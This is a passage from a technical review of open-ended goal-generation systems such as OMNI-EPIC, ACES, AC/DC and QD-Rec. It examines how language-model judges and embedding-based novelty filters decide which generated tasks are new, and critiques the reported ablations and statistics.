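In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 ordinary tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. If the agent progressed equally on all 105 learnable tasks, the 15 ordinary ones would get 14% of the training without the judge of interestingness and 99.4% with it. The table gives medians over ten runs, where a task counts as learned at a success rate of 20%.

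| Task selection | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All learnable tasks learned (of 105) | Mean success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 0.52 |
| Learning progress and judge | 14 | 82 | 0.78 |

With the judge, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect five pieces of it. The ranking was the same in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, where the agent learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

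The judge did about as well as an oracle that the researchers built to identify the interesting tasks. However, the researchers had also created the boring tasks, as repeats of the interesting ones, and the judge's prompt contained worked examples of the choice. The judge also helped in further tests where the boring tasks were combinations ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or synonyms ("gather wood"). These results are good evidence that a language model can recognise variants of tasks it has in front of it. They are weak evidence on whether it can recognise a valuable new goal. The list of tasks was also fixed, so there was no generator that could collapse.

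Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 proposed the tasks. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when it trained on randomly generated tasks selected by learning progress. But a random task could require up to ten conditions in sequence, so the agent may have learned more mainly because GPT-4 proposed easier tasks.

### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor and colleagues, has no fixed list of tasks. It invents them for a simulated R2D2 robot that can roll, turn, jump and push things. A cycle has six steps:

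1. The system picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the tasks with the most similar embeddings, up to five solved and five failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads them and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the environment in Python, including the objects, the rewards and a test of success. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
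4. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the whole archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the system discards it.
5. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. If the agent succeeds, the task enters the archive as solved. If it fails, the model revises the environment, and a task that still defeats the agent enters the archive as failed.

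The first step retrieves similar tasks because the researchers want old tasks to serve as stepping stones, and distant tasks would offer less to build on. In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The generator then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. Retrieval is also needed because the full archive is too long to fit in the prompt. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a partial view may even help, just as scientists and artists can benefit from not knowing everything that came before.

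When random tasks from the archive replaced the similar ones, agents learned 5 tasks, compared with 16 in the main run. Without the failed examples, agents learned 7, and the generator kept proposing tasks like those the agents had already failed. These counts come from one reported run of each version. They support this choice of examples as a way to get learnable tasks, but they don't measure variety.

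Retrieving similar tasks may reduce variety. The system picks its starting task uniformly from the archive, so common kinds of task get picked more often. Suppose the archive begins with three tasks of different kinds, and each new task is of the same kind as the one it started from. Each kind's share then settles at a level that depends on which tasks happen to be picked early, and the most common kind ends up with 61% of the archive on average. If the system first picked a kind at random, each would end up with a third. SPADE's memory also supplied past successes as starting points, which may have encouraged its run of mazes in a similar way. OMNI-EPIC's judge should counteract this by rejecting near-copies, but it compares each new task with only ten neighbours, so it can't detect that half the archive is about crossing platforms.

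### The two main ablations

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without an archive and a version without a judge. They measured coverage, the number of filled cells on a map of embeddings, in three runs per version. To save time, they skipped training in these runs and counted every task as solved. In five other runs per version, they trained agents and measured ANNECS-OMNI, the running total of tasks that are learnable, eventually solved, and interesting according to a language model. The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions on both measures.

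The coverage result is weaker than its reported significance suggests. Six scores can be split evenly between two versions in only 20 ways, so if the versions were equally good, the full system would still win every comparison 5% of the time. An exact test therefore can't give a p-value below 0.05, and the reported significance presumably relies on an approximation. In the shorter runs with training, the differences in coverage were in the same direction but not always significant. An exact test can give a much lower p-value in the five-run comparison, because winning every comparison by chance would happen only once in 252 times.

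The archive's contribution is also uncertain. Both models ran at temperature zero, so nearly all the variation between proposals had to come from the prompt. If removing the archive left the prompt almost constant, the generator would have returned much the same task every time, and any changing text might have helped. A fairer control would raise the temperature or put unrelated documents in the prompt, to separate the benefit of knowing past tasks from the benefit of a changing prompt.

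In the version without a judge, the researchers removed both the filter and the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt. The request may have mattered more, since the filter rejected only 1 of 23 tasks in the main run with training. The filter's prompt is lenient. A task needs only to be novel, surprising, fun to watch, challenging enough or useful to count as interesting, so a near-copy of an old task could pass because it is fun to watch.

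The full system scored the same on ANNECS-OMNI as on plain ANNECS because every task its agents learned also counted as interesting. This is unsurprising, since a language model had already approved each task on similar grounds. The full system also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, so its lead does not depend on a language model rating tasks as interesting. But plain ANNECS mostly measures how many suitable tasks the agents solved. That count is approximate, because the 50 participants in a study agreed with the automatic success checks only 72.7% of the time.

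### Two hundred tasks and the claim of endless innovation

The largest demonstration started from three tasks and ran for 200 iterations, again without training. Tasks about kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult terrain formed separate regions of the map. The generator added features absent from the starting tasks, such as moving platforms, levers and buttons.

It also produced clusters of variants. Around task 90, the robot repeatedly had to fetch something and bring it back. One version took place outdoors, another in connected rooms, and a third on two levels joined by a ramp. Some variants had several objects to fetch, or a time limit of three minutes instead of five. Faldor and colleagues argue that such variants could make an agent more robust, and they may well be right, but a person reading the list would probably consider many of them repeats.

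Some of the variety may also depend on the lack of training. One featured task is to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal scraps and planks and carrying them to the right bins, but the generator's prompt specifies a robot that can't pick up or carry anything. The generated code counts touching a brick as picking it up. With real training, failures would have steered the generator towards simpler tasks, so the 200 tasks are better evidence of what the model can propose than of what an agent could learn.

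In the runs with training, the ANNECS-OMNI curve kept rising, and Faldor and colleagues conclude that the system innovates "without stagnation" for as long as their computing budget allowed. Those runs covered only about 25 tasks each. By comparison, DeepMind's AdA agent kept surprising observers for about a month of training before it levelled off. Because ANNECS-OMNI is a running total, it would also keep rising even if novelty gradually declined. The researchers note that the system could stall if the generator alternated between kinds of task that the judge always rejects. They think this unlikely because task generation is random, but at temperature zero most of that randomness comes from the choice of the starting task.

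The environments may also resemble ones in the models' training data. The researchers searched online and found no copies, but the models could still have seen similar tasks. The researchers reply that such environments would still be useful for open-endedness. This is true if the observer is an agent that has never played football, but not if it is a person hoping for something new. They expect that a growing archive of discoveries could lead the models well beyond human data in longer runs, but nobody has tested this yet.

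Outside researchers were divided on this point in Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford said that the system isn't truly open-ended, because its language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University called language models "super normie", but thought that their tendency towards the average might help to produce tasks that are "novel but not too novel". Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, hopes that a good enough algorithm with a growing archive will eventually depart from human ways of thinking. His favourite of its inventions is clearing dishes from the tables in a crowded restaurant, and he also mentions dodgeball and football with two goals, all of which are new in the simulator but ordinary human activities.

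### Whether a language model can judge novelty

A judge in one of these systems may have to decide whether a goal differs from others in its prompt or whether it is new to the world. The OMNI experiments suggest that models can compare a goal with others in the prompt quite well. Most of the evidence on whether they can recognize something new to the world comes from research ideas and other texts, and it suggests that they do this less well.

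*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a benchmark, had language models rate the novelty of research ideas on a five-point scale. No model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, "not novel". The models mostly chose the third and fourth categories, so their ratings were only about one point off on average. An error of one point may be harmless when ranking ideas, but a filter must reject some goals, and these models almost never gave the rating that would justify rejection. Similarly, *NovBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models assessed academic papers more favourably than human reviewers did. Models fine-tuned on peer reviews leaned towards criticism instead and sometimes invented faults.

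The wording of the question may matter too. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes such evaluations as unstable. It compares prompts that ask which of two ideas is novel with prompts that ask which one conference reviewers judged novel.

Some evidence favours the judges. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's novelty scores helped predict which of two texts experts would prefer. Each extra point of difference in novelty multiplied the odds of preference by 1.88. The scores predicted preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index, which is based on overlap with existing text. This shows that the scores contain useful information, but experts can prefer a text for many reasons, so it doesn't show that the scores measure novelty accurately.

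People also disagree about what is interesting, and a single judge does not reproduce that disagreement. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared human and model ratings of mathematics problems and found that models matched some aspects of human judgement but generally missed its diversity. Suppose one person in ten would find "balance a potato on the toaster" fascinating and the rest would find it pointless. A judge that applies the majority view rejects this goal every time, while a panel of these people taking turns to judge would accept it a tenth of the time. Over a long run, a single judge could remove the odd goals that lead to unexpected results.

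Using a different model as the judge, as OMNI-EPIC does, may not help much, because different assistants tend to converge on the same ideas. Training a generator to produce goals the judge rates as interesting would make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and they propose updating it with human feedback.

Comparing outputs with the training data is a more direct test of familiarity. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) scores a model's output by how far its meaning is from the pretraining corpus. In a small check, a person who did not know the scores judged which answer in each of 149 pairs was more novel, and these judgments matched the scores 83% of the time. The same method could be used to test whether a goal generator moves away from its training data as its archive grows, if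 the developer has published that data.

### Fixed grids

An archive like OMNI-EPIC's can grow forever, but it has no record of what is missing. A grid has one cell for every combination of values of traits the designer chose in advance, so its empty cells show which combinations the system has not yet produced. The standard algorithm for filling a grid, MAP-Elites, repeatedly picks a stored entry, changes it at random, and works out which cell the result belongs in. It keeps the new entry if the cell is empty or if the entry scores higher than the current occupant.

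ACES, which invents programming puzzles, adapts this idea. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) describe a version in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* in which each cell is a combination of up to five skills from a list of 20, which gives 21,700 cells. The system picks a cell at random and takes one puzzle from each of the three nearest filled cells. It then prompts Llama 3 70B with these examples to write five harder puzzles that need exactly the chosen cell's skills. The same model tries each new puzzle 50 times, and the system keeps the puzzles the model solves at least once. Unlike MAP-Elites, ACES keeps several puzzles per cell, but it favours hard ones when choosing examples.

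After 6,400 attempts, ACES had filled about 700 cells, or 3% of the grid. That is better than it sounds, because 94% of the cells require four or five skills, while the puzzles usually received two or three labels. Most attempts therefore probably missed their targets, but the targets still helped, since a version with the same grid that asked only for variations on a stored puzzle filled far fewer cells. A generator with no archive, which always drew its examples from an existing dataset, also produced less varied puzzles, most of them easy. This last comparison is clearer evidence for archives than OMNI-EPIC's ablation, because the prompt kept changing even in the generator without an archive.

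*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* uses a stricter grid for games in a simulated child's bedroom. The grid's 11 traits include how many of a game's rules resemble each of nine typical kinds of play, such as throwing balls or stacking blocks. These traits define 2,000 cells, each holding one game. To score games, the researchers trained a function to distinguish 98 games invented by people from about 100,000 corrupted copies.

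The human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells. They contained 126 distinct structures, half of which appeared only once, while the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses. A goal generator that relies heavily on a few structures is therefore not necessarily less varied than people. Comparing the rare structures may be a better way to find a difference.

The search also filled the other 1,953 cells, which had no human example, but raters found those games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than games people had invented. The parts often did not fit together, as in a game that combined throwing golf balls with an unrelated task of placing blocks.

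Keeping only the highest-scoring game per cell has the opposite drawback. Raters found higher-scoring games more human-like and more fun, but less creative. The researchers suspect that the score favours the games most typical of the human collection. If so, the grid maintains variety between cells, but selecting by score favours the most typical game within each cell. Preference training may have a similar effect on text.

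| | OMNI-EPIC | ACES | Game generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A random stored task and its neighbours | A random cell, usually empty | A random stored game |
| What the archive keeps | Tasks the judge finds interesting | Solvable puzzles | The highest-scoring game in each cell |
| What the method makes varied | Whatever the judge counts as different | Combinations of 20 listed skills | Combinations of 11 chosen traits |
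| What it can miss | An archive dominated by one kind of task | Different ideas that need the same skills | Unlisted kinds of play and odd games within a cell |

A grid also limits what can count as new. If a kitchen grid had traits for cooking, cleaning and tidying, "hide the knife in the fridge" and "balance a potato on the toaster" would share a cell because neither has any of these traits, and MAP-Elites would keep only one of them. The game generator's designers based its traits on what they noticed in the human games, so a kind of play that no participant had thought of would have no trait of its own.

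### A later system with both parts

AC/DC, which Dai and colleagues at Sakana AI published in 2026, uses a growing archive and a judge to develop a population of language models together with the tasks that test them. A large model writes each new task from one parent task and three random tasks from the archive, and makes it harder than the parent, easier or just different, depending on how many models solved the parent. Another model compares the new task with the three most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little.

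Removing this novelty filter had only a modest effect on the share of benchmark questions that at least one of eight selected models could answer. The share fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 points when all the evolutionary components were removed together. Like OMNI-EPIC's result, this suggests that the filter contributes less than the rest of the system, though the share reflects what the models learned, not how varied the tasks were.

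The expert reviewers judged most of the sampled tasks to be outside the range of standard benchmarks, but rated only 37.8% of the sample as creative, compared with 6.1% of the benchmark tasks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed model to write tasks limits how far the system can explore, and suggest letting the evolved models write them. They stopped their runs at an arbitrary point, so it is unknown for AC/DC too whether new tasks would have kept appearing.

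## Tests of novelty filters in embedding space

Having a language model judge every proposed goal is slow, and its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt. A novelty filter applies a fixed rule instead, rejecting any goal whose embedding is too close to that of a goal in the archive. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of the proposed goal.
2. Compute its cosine similarity to every goal in the archive and keep the largest value.
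3. If that value is above a threshold, discard the goal and ask the generator for another.
4. Otherwise, accept the goal and add its embedding to the archive.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the archive holds two goals with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the candidate goal has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For the candidate and the second stored goal, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

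| Candidate | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0.6, 0.8) | Largest | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Reject | Reject |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Accept | Reject |

If no embedding can contain a negative number, the archive is already full at a threshold of 0.7, because every vector is too close to one of the two stored goals. At 0.9 there is room for (0, 1) and then only one more goal. With hundreds of dimensions the archive can hold an extremely large number of goals, but that number is still finite for any fixed encoder (the model that computes the embeddings) and any threshold below 1. By the counting argument of Sigaud and colleagues, an archive behind such a filter cannot grow forever. Goals for a single kitchen probably occupy a small part of the space, so an archive of them could fill up much sooner.

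### What to embed and where to set the threshold

Designers often embed a goal's description because it is available before the agent attempts the goal. Dai and colleagues' AC/DC system embeds a short form with the task's name, description and estimated difficulty, the capability it measures, and an example instruction. R-Diverse compares questions by embedding the code that solves them, because this removes some differences in phrasing. The agent's behaviour is the most direct evidence of which skill a goal requires, but it is available only after the agent has attempted the goal, too late for the filter to save that effort.

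Text that goals share makes their embeddings more similar. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a system that picks items from a fixed list, such as companies to buy or customers to approach, and has a language model write a reason for each choice. The system embeds each reason together with the item's profile. Customer profiles average about 685 words, so two quite different reasons for approaching the same customer would probably have very similar embeddings. A goal generator would have the same problem if it embedded every goal with the same description of the setting, such as a kitchen.

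A similarity threshold chosen for one encoder may not work for another. In QD-Rec's search for companies that Disney might acquire, the average similarity between archive entries was 0.68 with an OpenAI encoder and 0.48 in a single rerun with a Qwen encoder. At a threshold of 0.6, a pair of average similarity would count as too similar with the OpenAI encoder but not with the Qwen encoder.

Published thresholds vary too. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a system that evolves computer programs, rejects a program if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.95. *SAND-Math* (2025), which generates mathematics questions, uses 0.85. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte use a threshold of about 0.9 for neural network designs in *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026). They measure how many ten-token sequences two programs share, so their threshold is not comparable with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

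A designer could calibrate the threshold on pairs of goals with a wide range of similarities. For each pair, an agent would train on one goal and then attempt the other. If it succeeded immediately and an untrained agent failed, the two goals probably require much the same skill. Plotting the results against similarity would show how many pairs each threshold would misclassify. This would require some training, but the same pairs could also be used to compare encoders.

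Instead of rejecting a goal that is too similar to a stored one, the system can reduce the proposer's reward, as R-Diverse does, or add the closest stored goal to the generator's next prompt and ask for something different. In QD-Rec, a language model compares an entry that isn't novel with its nearest neighbour, without being told which is new, and the new entry replaces the old one if the model prefers it. A goal archive could use this rule to replace a vaguely worded goal with a more precise version without growing.

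### Same skill in new words, new skill in similar words

A filter can accept a goal that only rewords an old one and reject a goal that requires a new skill but uses familiar words. The pairs below are invented, and the third column is a guess at the result with a typical encoder.

| Stored goal | Proposed goal | Likely decision | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry a potato | Brown some spud slices in hot oil | Accept | Same |
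| Hide the knife in the fridge | Leave the blade somewhere cold and out of sight | Accept | Same |
| Slice a potato with the knife | Slice a potato without the knife | Reject | Different |
| Open the fridge after the toaster pops | Open the fridge before the toaster pops | Reject | Different |

Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the two potato-frying goals have a similarity of 0.75 and the two potato-slicing goals 0.95, no threshold handles both pairs correctly. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their own filter can make both errors. It can accept a network that does the same thing as an earlier one but is written in a different coding style, and block a network with a new structure if its code looks similar to earlier code.

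Wrongly rejected goals are harder to notice than reworded goals that the filter accepts, because accepted goals are visible in the archive, while rejected goals disappear unless the system logs them. Occasionally reading a sample of rejected goals would be an easy way to check whether the filter is removing good ideas.

Filters also tend to accept nonsense, because nonsensical text is usually far from everything else. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* identifies this as a weakness of its novelty score. Its researchers read 50 unprompted texts from each of four small models and judged between 0% and 16% of them incoherent, depending on the model.

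As the archive fills and a novelty filter accepts fewer sensible goals, even a small amount of nonsense from the generator can become a large share of what the filter accepts. Suppose 5% of proposals are nonsense and the filter accepts all of the nonsense. If it also accepts 50% of the sensible goals, about 10% of the accepted goals are nonsense. That share rises to 34% if it accepts 10% of the sensible goals, and to 84% if it accepts 1%. A novelty filter therefore needs a separate check that goals make sense and are achievable.

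### What rejection costs

A filter can't create new goals. It only chooses among the goals the generator already proposes. If it accepts a proportion $a$ of independent proposals, each goal $g$ that it allows has the probability

$$p(g \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(g)}{a}.$$

Suppose the generator proposes "balance a potato on the toaster" once in a million tries. If the filter accepts 1% of proposals and always accepts this one, the goal makes up one in 10,000 accepted goals, 100 times its share of proposals. But each accepted goal takes 100 proposals on average, so the potato goal still takes an average of a million proposals to appear.

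The expected number of proposals per accepted goal is $1/a$. For generator A from the earlier example, which proposes 1,000 goals with equal probability, a filter that blocked only exact repeats would give these figures:

| Goals already stored | Acceptance rate | Expected proposals for the next goal | Expected proposals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 690 |
| 900 | 10% | 10 | 2,300 |
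| 990 | 1% | 100 | 4,560 |

These are averages, and waits can be much longer. At an acceptance rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 proposals in a row will fail.

Acceptance rates can be low in practice. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) had three language models modify neural networks for 22 cycles and filtered the designs by code overlap. Of the designs that had already passed an accuracy test, the filter accepted 14.0%, 12.2% and 8.6% for the three models. The paper attributes these rates to a strict filter and rapid exhaustion of distinct designs rather than a failure to diversify, although running out of distinct designs quickly is itself a limit on variety. However, accepted designs continued to appear throughout the 22 cycles.

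The position of the filter in the pipeline also affects how long it takes to produce each accepted design. Khalid and colleagues checked for novelty only after training each network for one epoch (one pass through the training data). Generating a design took 0.7 to 1.5 minutes on one graphics processor, and training it took another 1 to 5. If one valid design in ten were novel, each accepted design would take 17 to 65 minutes. Checking for novelty before training would reduce this to between 8 and 20 minutes. An early check would save much more time for goals that require millions of steps of agent training.

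Resampling can also fail completely. At temperature zero, an unchanged prompt normally produces the same goal again, so a filter that rejected it once would keep rejecting it. The system has to raise the temperature or change the prompt, for example by adding the rejected goal to it. Changing the prompt may lead the generator to propose goals it otherwise rarely would, but the filter isn't the source of that benefit.

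A filter also does not prevent separate runs from converging if each run has its own archive. A shared archive would prevent this, but simultaneous proposals need an extra check. QD-Rec compares up to 20 proposals at once with the same copy of the archive, so two nearly identical proposals could both look new. It therefore also compares the accepted proposals with one another and removes near-duplicates.

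### Letting a judge decide

In AC/DC, embeddings are used only to select the three stored tasks that the judge compares with a new one. The judge considers the new task's subject, its difficulty, the capabilities it measures and whether the agent succeeded at it. Dai and colleagues chose this design because tasks with similar wording can have very different meanings. A judge could in principle recognise that slicing a potato without a knife is a new challenge. But it can't detect that a goal is a rewording of an earlier one if the original isn't among the three selected tasks.

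About 1,000 tasks passed AC/DC's quality and novelty filters and about 1,000 failed, so the novelty filter rejected at most around half. The archive's Vendi score kept rising over the generations, but by less each time. At generation 45 of 50, the system still added 71 tasks, of which 23 were harder versions of old tasks and 48 were intended to be new. Dai and colleagues see these late additions as evidence that the judge recognises differences that the embeddings don't capture, but it's also possible that the judge had begun to accept near-copies. The slowing rise in the Vendi score doesn't prove that the generator's range of ideas was narrowing, because the score would rise quickly and then level off even if that range stayed constant.

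Benchmark results dropped slightly when Dai and colleagues removed this filter, but this is only weak evidence that it helped. The share of questions that at least one selected model could answer fell from 69.00% to 68.63% with eight models and from 60.82% to 60.32% with three. The first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021) and the second was not (p = 0.125), but both tests resampled the benchmarks rather than repeating the evolutionary run. In two repeated runs with another model family, scores on individual benchmarks had an average standard deviation of 1.80 points with eight models, so a difference of 0.37 points could easily be due to chance. The ablation removed the embedding search and the judge together, so it can't separate their effects.

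QD-Rec uses almost the same procedure, with three nearest neighbours and a language model as judge. The main experiments had five runs of 1,000 proposals per setting, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons and GPT-5.6 judging them. The archives grew throughout the runs, but the mean distance between pairs of entries changed little after about the first 100 proposals. Ishida and colleagues suggest this is because a judge, rather than a distance threshold, decides what enters the archive, so new entries can fill in the region the archive already covers.

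This may be right, but a flat mean distance is weak evidence for it. If a generator's proposals are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected distance between two of them is the same after 100 proposals as after 1,000. Adding a distance threshold wouldn't necessarily change the mean much either. If 11 goals are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, the mean distance between pairs is 0.40. With 101 goals, the mean falls only to 0.34, although the gap between neighbours shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. The distance to the nearest neighbour would show whether later entries were crowding together, but it isn't one of the four measures Ishida and colleagues report.

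The archive grew much faster for some subjects than for others. When QD-Rec recommended research papers to an AI startup, its archive ended with an average of 789 entries, so nearly four in five proposals added one. When it looked for customers for an online learning service, the archive ended with only 82. Ishida and colleagues estimate that the most expensive type of run, in the customer setting, cost about $62, or roughly 75 cents per entry. All three versions of QD-Rec used the same filter, so the experiments can't measure how much it contributed.

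### Results with and without a filter

*ShinkaEvolve* provides the closest direct comparison of a filter and a judge. It evolved programs to solve a circle-packing problem (fitting circles into a space without overlap) and compared accepting every program, rejecting programs with an embedding similarity above 0.95, and adding a language model to judge novelty. The embedding filter improved results substantially over no filter, and adding the judge improved them only slightly more. *ShinkaEvolve* concludes that embedding similarity is already an effective measure of novelty without the extra cost of a judge.

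This conclusion may not carry over to goals. In circle packing, a near-copy of an old program will usually score about the same, so rejecting it saves an evaluation. But an agent may need to practise several similar goals before it masters a skill. ShinkaEvolve's comparison also measured how well the programs packed circles, so it doesn't show whether the filter and the judge agreed about what was new.

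Khalid and colleagues tested a filter in a system whose generator keeps learning. In each of 22 cycles, their language model designed networks and was then trained on the designs that passed the filter and reached a set accuracy. The system accumulated 455 distinct designs with the filter and 220 without it, while the networks' mean accuracy was almost the same (42.3% and 42.0%). A filter can have a larger effect here than with a fixed generator because it keeps near-copies out of the training data, where they would make further near-copies more likely.

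The size of the difference is uncertain, however. From cycle 11 onwards, the full system adjusted the number of designs it generated to collect at least 30 new ones per cycle. Those 12 cycles supplied 368 of the 455 designs, or about 31 per cycle, so the total depends partly on that target. Khalid and colleagues do not report how many designs were generated without the filter. If there were fewer than with it, that explains some of the difference. The steady supply of new designs is also weak evidence that the generator's output stayed diverse, because the system could compensate for a falling acceptance rate by generating more.

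### Comparing goals with the web

A filter that uses only an archive can reduce repetition but has no effect on familiarity. The filter in *SAND-Math* compares each generated question with the text of 20 web search results and keeps the question only if its highest similarity is at most 0.85. This tests whether something similar already exists online, which is much closer to what a person would mean by "new". On its own, though, this filter would accept the same original question twice, because it doesn't compare generated questions with one another.

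A goal generator could use both kinds of filter, but the web filter would also make mistakes. The search might miss a page that describes the same goal in other words, and a short excerpt might not include enough of the page to show the match. For a household robot, the web filter would also remove many of the most useful goals.
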